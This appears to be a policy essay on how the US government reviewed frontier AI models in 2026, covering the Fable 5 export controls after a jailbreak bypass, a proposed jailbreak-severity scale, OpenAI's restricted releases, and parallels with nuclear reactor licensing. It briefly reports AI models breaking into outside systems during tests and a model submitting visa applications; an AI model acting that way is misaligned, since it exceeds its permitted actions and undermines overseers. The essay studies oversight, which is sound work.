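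Commerce's best answer is probably that access can give away part of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this by comparison with ordinary software. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce. He thinks some dangerous answers from a model might themselves count as controlled technology, but that a ban on all foreign access could be justified only if Fable's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

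No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane report in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The *Chenery* cases would not have decided the suit for the government, because they let an agency choose how to use a power that Congress has given it, but Legion disputed that Congress had given Commerce this power.

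### The terms of clearance

On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of named organizations. His letter also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if officials worried mostly about who would use the model, because they can vet a list of infrastructure companies but not the general public.

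On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. He wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had denied that his order authorized any approval requirement.

In his letter, Lutnick listed three things that Anthropic had agreed to do: look for security risks and deal with them proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Commerce could bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026), so the commitments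 are in effect conditions. They also cover models that Anthropic hasn't built yet, which means the company has already negotiated part of its next approval.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that in over 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon found. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few attempts that succeed don't produce enough detail to help an attacker, and that it also monitors for misuse. But the 99% figure applies only to this technique, and outsiders can't infer from it how well the classifier would block others.

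The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. Fable already had an unusually wide "safety margin", meaning that Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. Anthropic did not say how many more requests the new classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot compare the added burden on legitimate users with the gain in security.

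CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the shutdown. The NSA and CAISI did not necessarily disagree, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but CAISI's results would help show how serious the weakness was. Days after the June 2 order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

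Anthropic also promised the government closer cooperation:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff working alongside the testers;
- quick notice of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and an advance look at its reports on threats;
- joint research, for which Anthropic would provide dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power;
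- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Early access and quick notice are easy for a developer to provide and help the government a lot. The research commitment should worry rivals with similar models more. A company that investors value at more than $900 billion can easily lend the government staff and computers, but a small developer in Pell's position may not be able to, and officials could come to expect the same help from every developer. Testers who rely on an applicant's experts and equipment may also find it harder to refuse that applicant, even if nobody intends this.

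### Who should say how serious a bypass is?

During the dispute neither side could point to an agreed measure of how dangerous a bypass is. Anthropic therefore began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It proposes to score each bypass, or "jailbreak", on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or common tools offer the same help | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts |
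| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In the draft it published in July, Anthropic adds up the scores and converts them into a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if the formula seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, the assessment ends at level 0.

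Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a bypass had led a model to find the flaw when no other tool could, the bypass would have been serious. Today the same bypass would be at level 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic's own case would probably rank near the bottom too. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws that Fable did in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was therefore proposing a measure that implied the government had overreacted when it had just stopped Anthropic's product. The measure may still be right, since blocking Fable does little to stop criminals if they can get the same help elsewhere.

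The scale doesn't obviously favor Anthropic over its competitors. A bypass of the strongest model on the market adds the most to what attackers already have, so the leading developer will tend to get the worst scores. If Pell releases an equally strong model six months later, a bypass of it will score lower. The greater weakness is that the baseline rises with every release. A capability that counts as alarming this year may count as nothing once several companies sell it, even though it is just as harmful, so a regulator would also want some fixed limits.

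Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that AI companies may have technical expertise that governments lack, along with strong commercial incentives that don't necessarily match the public's interests. Anthropic knows more than almost anyone about how its safeguards fail, but it and its partners also have a commercial stake, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Claude models through their cloud services. The draft provides useful expertise, but it also lets the first applicant help write the standard for everyone else.

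How much that matters depends on who can change the draft and who decides what follows from a score. Anthropic has asked for criticism, and it lets any researcher report cyber jailbreaks of Fable without signing a confidentiality agreement. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (AI Frontiers) calls this markedly more transparent than usual. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Wider industry involvement makes it less likely that the scale will suit only one company, but the scale is still being written by the companies whose products it would judge. They can reasonably design the measurements, but the government should decide for itself which score justifies taking a model off the market.

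### Did the government have good reason?

Officials had a serious worry because, by Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a bypass of Fable gave the public the same abilities, foreign military intelligence services could use them, as Lutnick feared, and the government could not spend months writing a rule first. Anthropic ran the models on computers it could control, so a shutdown would work and would be easy to reverse if it proved unnecessary. Acting first can be sensible even on thin evidence when the possible harm is large and the remedy is reversible.

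Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos, Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the workaround exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Johnson writes in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* that by all accounts the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The public evidence favors Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied much of it and the NSA's analysis isn't public.

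The shutdown also had drawbacks. Anthropic said that it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom used it to repair software. It added that treating every narrow bypass this way would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers, because nobody can yet make a model that resists every such attempt. The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

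Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that no one knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He dislikes the FDA's way of approving drugs, but thinks the White House has created something worse, "a licensing system in disguise" without the public reasons and chances to appeal that a formal system would offer.

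Wired had reported the NSA's review, so he is wrong to write that there was no report of an expert evaluation behind the letter. He also concludes that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part in testing before the launch, so the case gives developers a different reason to worry, which is that taking part may not protect them. His broader point still has some support, because the framework does not seem very voluntary. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in Trump's order, S&P Global (2026) reported.

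### What a later applicant could learn

If Pell had wanted to release a similar model in July 2026, it could have drawn practical lessons from Anthropic's experience. It should give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and have someone senior ready to respond to them within the hour. It should fix a reported bypass even if it considers the bypass trivial. It should expect to serve a short list of trusted organizations before the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. It should also find a way to verify its users' nationality, so that a similar letter wouldn't force it to cut off Americans too.

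Pell couldn't tell from any of this whether its model was safe enough. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether other available models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard, and which criteria it would use to restore access. Pell would need the same answers, and the letters that cleared Anthropic don't contain them. Pell can't tell whether officials demanded the 99% block rate or accepted what Anthropic achieved. It also can't tell whether the offer of computing power helped secure the clearance.

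Officials may have learned a lot from the case, and such learning is one of the main arguments for deciding case by case. Kessler said that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models, and pointed to CAISI when a member of Congress asked who had done the analysis. But if the government doesn't share the results, only officials can use them. Pell would have trouble arguing that its model deserves the same treatment as Fable, because it doesn't know which facts about Fable mattered. In September, Axios asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei, and he replied that the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

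Commerce had good reason to keep some of the record secret, since a detailed account of the bypass could help attackers. But it could have disclosed what kind of capability concerned it, what level of protection it found sufficient and all of Anthropic's commitments, without showing anyone how to get past the safeguards.

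## How the review of other frontier models developed from June to December 2026

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 when Commerce shut down Anthropic's models, which makes it the nearest real counterpart to Pell. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and added, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber".

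If the source is right, Anthropic's model had become the standard for deciding which releases needed attention. But OpenAI's limited release can't have been based on Anthropic's final terms, because the two negotiations overlapped. OpenAI's limited release began on June 26, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of named organizations and four days before he cleared Fable 5. Officials seem to have taken the same approach with both companies at the same time, allowing trusted organizations access first.

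### OpenAI's thirteen days of limited release

About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. Only approval would have given officials a veto. Axios' account seems more likely, since it adds that OpenAI hadn't expected the government to approve each customer.

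OpenAI's tests gave officials some reason for concern. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest cyber capability level in its safety policy. The company also warned that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. So the limits may reflect OpenAI's own caution as well as the government's request.

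CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 9 the company released GPT-5.6 to the public, 13 days later than planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe them, as Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

OpenAI faced less disruption than Anthropic, whose Fable 5 had been offline for almost three weeks. It may have helped that OpenAI had been showing officials its model for about a month before the limited release, or that officials had just dealt with a similar case. Outsiders can't tell, because neither OpenAI nor the officials have published the changes OpenAI made during the talks. A third developer would know that something had changed, but not what officials cared about.

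OpenAI wrote that it accepted the limits as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Altman expected the next review to be "much smoother" because OpenAI now understood the process. He is probably right, but companies that have already been through an unpublished procedure know it best, which is the advantage Galanter saw in repeat players.

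### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra

On July 21, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. It was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

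The table compares four releases between June and September. A dash means that Forlini's report on Google's model gives no detail.

| Release | Checks before wide release | Timing | Limits on early users | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Testing before launch; more after the shutdown | Fable offline from June 12 to July 1 | Mythos returned first, for named organizations | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
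| GPT-5.6 | Previews for officials; CAISI testing | About a month of previews, then 13 days of limited release | About 20 companies | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber | Government access before release | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI added safety testing | Paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days" | Organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program; strongest cyber abilities for a few trusted testers | Critical cyber capability |

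Before Commerce intervened, Anthropic's Project Glasswing already gave selected organizations access first. Officials then used a similar arrangement for the return of Mythos and for GPT-5.6, and by September OpenAI had a program of its own. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares Astra's release with that of Mythos. Anthropic, the first applicant, had designed this safeguard for its own product, and it became common practice within a few months. That isn't necessarily bad, because defenders who get a model early can repair their systems before attackers get it too.

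It's harder to see a consistent standard in the timing. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI considered less dangerous, was limited to about 20 companies for 13 days, while OpenAI expected to open Astra to paying customers within days. OpenAI had strengthened its protections for Astra and done extra testing beforehand, which may explain the difference. But a rival planning a release can't tell from these two cases how long it should wait.

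### The August framework

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, a White House official said on August 3 that the voluntary framework required by Trump's June order was complete, but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

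Forlini's sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and various smaller companies attended a meeting about the framework the next day. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts can be true if officials briefed a few companies separately.

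The June order classified the test of cyber capabilities and the threshold, but not the framework itself. When Axios asked about this, the official replied that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There's a decent case for hiding the threshold, because a developer could otherwise tune a model to score just below it. It's much harder to see why the length of a review or how officials choose trusted partners should be secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

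Nolan's sources and other press reports give a partial picture of the contents:

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Officials haven't clearly defined either term.
- A developer that takes part submits its model in a form as close to launch-ready as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review, not a single agency.
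- The model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of access.

Reviewing a nearly finished model lets officials test what the public will get. However, by then the developer has paid for the training and probably promised customers a release date, so any change officials ask for will be expensive.

During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", reportedly. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, in which case a company could make little internal use of its new model while it waited. The word might also mean government employees, which would fit the order's requirement for protection against insiders who leak or steal.

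### Open models and smaller developers

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. If so, it leaves out the releases for which a review would be most valuable, because nobody can undo them. This may be because the open models that most worry US officials come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are very unlikely to volunteer for an American review. But that isn't a reason to deny American developers of open models a clear way to submit them.

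Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that they fear the framework will entrench "government-approved" closed models. The exemption helps them by sparing them a 30-day review as they try to catch up with the leaders, but customers may read a review as a seal of approval. A hospital choosing between a closed model that officials have examined and an open one from Pell may well pick the closed one, even if Pell's is just as safe. Companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they may submit a model for review.

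This harm is mostly a prediction for now, since Nolan names none of the developers who complained and reports no lost sales. The complaint is still reasonable, because officials could address most of it with little effort by publishing the criteria and letting any developer apply.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. He concedes that no single step created this system, but argues that together the steps let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. The export controls on Anthropic act as a threat to anyone who declines to take part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute,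 a free-market think tank, has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The White House had already rejected this description in July, after reports that it had given GPT-5.6 a "green light". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a statement from an official that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also pointed out that Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing.

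The official was right that the order required nothing of OpenAI. But according to Axios, Lutnick had wanted to be sure that the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, and two weeks before the limited release he had forced a competitor's models off the market. A developer who has seen that will probably treat a request as an instruction. Conner somewhat overstates the effect of Anthropic's treatment when he presents it as the cause of OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI was already showing officials its model before the shutdown. The claim that the review is voluntary would be much easier to believe if a developer released a comparable model without it and Commerce took no action.

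Conner worries more about political abuse. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But if officials did choose partners for such reasons, the framework's secrecy would make it hard to find out.

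### The September commitment and the December deadlines

In the autumn the administration turned from releases to how companies control their own models. By then AI models from several companies had broken into outside computer systems during tests. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and to give staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. They also promised outside audits and an independent board committee to review progress.

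Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. The agreement leaves the companies in charge, unlike the licensing that Londoño objected to in the summer.

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An incident at Anthropic, in which a model under test submitted visa applications, prompted the task force's first action, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. In response, the task force's leaders warned every AI company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day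 clock*.

This is the clearest example from these months of one company's case leading to a demand on all companies. In June, Anthropic had promised the government quick notice of misuse and bypasses, and by October officials expected prompt reports from every company. The visa applications, rather than the June terms, seem to have prompted the warning, so the episode resembles Schauer's vivid case more than a precedent in the strict sense. Extending the demand to every company was probably sensible, because reporting an incident takes a small developer little work and gives officials information they would otherwise lack.

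The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Its first official meeting produced no new rules. On December 3 it met the six signatories again, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. The companies agreed to the following dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

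- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

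### Who will write the standards?

The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". "Minimum" suggests a baseline that all six companies share, but "internal" suggests that each company writes its own standards. The second reading fits the wording better. Officials could still push for a shared baseline, since Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the agreement.

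If each company writes its own standards, the auditor may be checking the company against its own promises. All six companies could then pass while protecting the public to very different degrees. Shared standards would make the audits comparable, but these six, which are among the largest companies in the industry, would probably have had the most say in them.

The commitment formally applies only to its signatories, which don't include Microsoft or Amazon, but it may affect other developers too. Business customers could ask them for the same audit, and a court deciding whether Pell took reasonable care could look at what the leading companies do. If an audit and a monitoring team cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 30% for one with $10 million. Standards that scale with a model's capabilities would avoid much of this problem,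 because a small developer with a weak model would need fewer controls.

### Access is not yet capture

The large developers had access to the government. Three of them commented on the August draft, OpenAI kept experts in Washington while officials reviewed its model, and six companies agreed on deadlines directly with the task force. But any regulator of frontier AI would have to talk to these companies, since they know the most about the models. Calling this capture would require evidence that officials served the companies at the public's expense. Such evidence could be that the August framework became more lenient after the three developers commented, or that officials refused a newcomer for lacking a safeguard they never asked of OpenAI. Outsiders can't check for either while the framework and the reasons for decisions stay private.

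Some of the evidence points against regulatory capture. Officials shut down Anthropic's best products and delayed OpenAI's, and both companies objected. Stigler expected a captured regulator to keep newcomers out, but the reported framework puts the burden of review on the leading companies and not on developers of open models.

The September commitment looks more favorable to industry because the companies will police themselves and hire their own auditors, with no announced penalty for failing. A regulator can also serve firms by asking too little of them. But Duball notes that Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and he might have preferred self-regulation even if no company had lobbied for it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the commitment as a start, so stricter requirements may follow.

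In July Altman responded to reports that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake in the company. He said there were "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Smillie. It is unclear from his reply which parts of the reports were wrong. Such a financial tie would be more serious than meetings, because it would give the government a direct interest in seeing OpenAI's models approved and its competitors' models delayed.

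## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States from 1954

The AI reviews of 2026 are too recent and too secret for outsiders to trace how decisions on individual models turn into standards. Historians have traced this process for nuclear reactors across several decades of licensing, often using the regulator's own files. Nuclear officials had a similar problem. A severe accident was unlikely but could have been catastrophic, so they couldn't wait to learn from accidents what to require.

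The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC's staff soon wrote general rules on subjects like radiation exposure and the qualifications of reactor operators. But they had to judge reactor designs case by case, because engineers knew too little about reactors and the AEC wanted companies to try different types (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010). For example, nobody could confidently predict how radiation would change the materials inside a reactor.

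According to a LessWrong *Book Review* of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) officials had no accidents to learn from, so they imagined the worst one that might realistically happen and asked designers to prove that the public would be safe even then. Officials could apply this test without much experience, but each approval rested on calculations that nobody had checked against a real accident.

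### Two steps and a broad test

A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and then an operating license to run it. Before granting the operating license, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to find that the reactor would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", a standard that gave it wide discretion. For the construction permit, the AEC's own regulation required only "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of the general type proposed could run at that site "without undue risk", and the company could supply missing technical details later.

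The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, reviewed each application before the commissioners decided on it. In 1956 the panel's chairman told Congress that whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

The two steps let companies build while researchers were still working on open safety questions. This saves years if the research finishes in time and the results are reassuring, but it also means the regulator makes its final decision after the company has spent most of the money.

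### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The plant, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about reactors cooled with ordinary water. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reported that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at this site without danger to the public.

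The AEC was under pressure to show that private industry was making progress, because some members of Congress wanted the government to build reactors itself. While the AEC was still evaluating the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony on August 8. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Harold Vance, who voted for the permit and thought that waiting for the answers might delay a very important program.

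The AEC refused to give the ACRS report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the ACRS in law, making its reports on license applications public, and requiring a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC had opposed all three changes. Schauer warned that vivid cases lead to bad general rules, but this one led to fairly good ones, probably because Congress changed who could see the evidence and drew no conclusions from the case about how to build reactors.

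Three labor unions challenged the permit, and the AEC held long hearings. In 1959 it confirmed the permit but admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. A federal appeals court set the permit aside because it thought the AEC had to settle the safety question before construction.

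In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with two justices dissenting. The majority read the statute as a step-by-step procedure in which the AEC could wait until the operating license to make its definitive safety finding. Reactors were changing fast, the justices reasoned, and engineers might solve a problem that looked insuperable "in the very process of construction itself". The AEC had also used the same procedure for all nine developmental power reactors it had permitted so far, and Congress had known about it and had not stopped it. The company was building at its own risk, and the government conceded that the AEC could not consider the investment when it decided on the operating license.

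Justice William Douglas did not believe that officials could ignore the millions a company had already invested in a reactor when deciding whether to license it. He wrote that by that point "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant".

Douglas's point holds even if officials are firm and impartial. In a hypothetical example, a reactor costs 10 to build, will produce electricity worth 12 and has expected accident losses of 5. Before construction the project is worth 12 − 10 − 5 = −3, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits should refuse it. Once the plant exists, nobody can get the 10 back, and running it is worth 12 − 5 = 7. The same regulator should now approve the reactor, although it has learned nothing new about safety. A regulator can avoid this reversal only if it asks whether protection is adequate and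 disregards the costs, as the law required of the AEC.

The AEC eventually licensed the Fermi reactor. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though without a dangerous release of radiation. One license doesn't prove that money decided the matter, since the company had agreed to run tests to answer the ACRS's questions. Two other projects give Douglas's argument some support. Faced with public protests and doubts among regulators, utilities gave up plans for reactors in New York City and at Bodega Bay, California, before building either plant.

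As reporters describe it, the US framework for frontier AI models has only the second of the two steps, when the momentum Douglas feared is strongest.

### Where to put a reactor

The AEC's first attempt to turn its decisions into a general standard concerned reactor sites. The government had put its earliest reactors far from cities, then allowed some closer to towns if a containment building, a thick shell of steel or concrete, surrounded them. Officials learned from these projects that containment could replace some distance, but not how much. In 1959 the staff drafted criteria that relied mainly on distance. Industry and the ACRS objected that these were too rigid, as Walker (1992) recounts in *Containing the Atom*, and the AEC adopted looser guidelines that took effect in 1962. It called them an "interim measure" and kept judging sites one at a time.

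Under the guidelines, each applicant was to calculate how much radiation a major accident would release and how far away people would have to live. The AEC moved its sample calculation to a separate document because industry feared that regulators would treat the result as a fixed requirement.

In December 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build a reactor of 1,000 megawatts in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. (Sizes here refer to electrical output.) The sample calculation called for:

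- a zone of one mile around the reactor under the utility's full control, where normally nobody would live;
- a thinly populated area out to 16.5 miles;
- at least 21.5 miles to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people.

The utility's site measured 675 by 550 feet, and about five million people lived or worked within five miles. The company argued that safety equipment would make up for the small site and large nearby population. "Either these plants are safe to build or they're not," said its chairman, Harland Forbes. His remark identified a real difficulty for the AEC, which, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference* puts it, had to explain why a reactor safe enough for the countryside wasn't safe enough for New York.

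One good reason to keep reactors out of cities is that an accident there would harm far more people, so the same small probability is less acceptable. But the AEC never wrote this reasoning into a rule. After Consolidated Edison withdrew its proposal for a reactor in Queens, officials informally barred reactors from densely populated cities but accepted some suburban sites. They did not define the limit, so later applicants could tell that Queens was too crowded but not how many people nearby would rule out a site.

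### Approving Dresden II without setting a precedent

In 1965 Commonwealth Edison asked to build a second reactor at its Dresden site, in a rural area about 40 miles from Chicago. At 715 megawatts, it would be considerably larger than any reactor the AEC had licensed. David Okrent, a physicist on the ACRS, asked what would happen if the pressure vessel, the steel container around the reactor's core, burst. A representative of General Electric, which was to build the reactor, suggested that the containment building could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

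The ACRS considered a complete break of the pressure vessel very unlikely and endorsed the application because few people lived nearby. But it didn't want utilities to cite its approval as a precedent for similar reactors near cities, so in November 1965 it sent the AEC a separate letter asking for better inspection of pressure vessels and for designs that would limit the damage if one broke.

The staff pointed out that the AEC would have to require such precautions of all plants, not only city reactors. Industry representatives were angry. "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine," one complained. In less than two years, a concern that came up in one application led to a general standard. The AEC issued detailed criteria, which it described as guidelines, for building and inspecting pressure vessels in August 1967.

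The ACRS handled the precedent sensibly by stating that the remote site justified the approval and by saying publicly what it still didn't know. The letters that cleared Fable 5 gave later applicants no such guidance.

### Approvals that outran experience

The argument that limited knowledge justifies case-by-case approval assumes that few similar cases will come up before the regulator learns more. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968, much faster than anyone could learn from them. Manufacturers designed the new plants by scaling up smaller ones, a practice known as design by extrapolation.

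| Plant | Size in megawatts | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden I | 202 | In operation from 1960 |
| Indian Point | 275, of which 163 from the reactor | In operation by 1962 |
| Oyster Creek | 515 | Ordered in 1963, in operation from 1969 |
| Dresden II | 715 | Endorsed by the ACRS in 1965 |
| Browns Ferry, each of two reactors | 1,065 | Ordered in 1966 |

In the six years between the order for Oyster Creek and its first commercial power, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Of these, 28 were between 800 and 1,100 megawatts, roughly four to five times the size of the largest plants operators had experience with, which were about 200 megawatts. The AEC therefore approved all 38 before it could learn from Oyster Creek's commercial operation.

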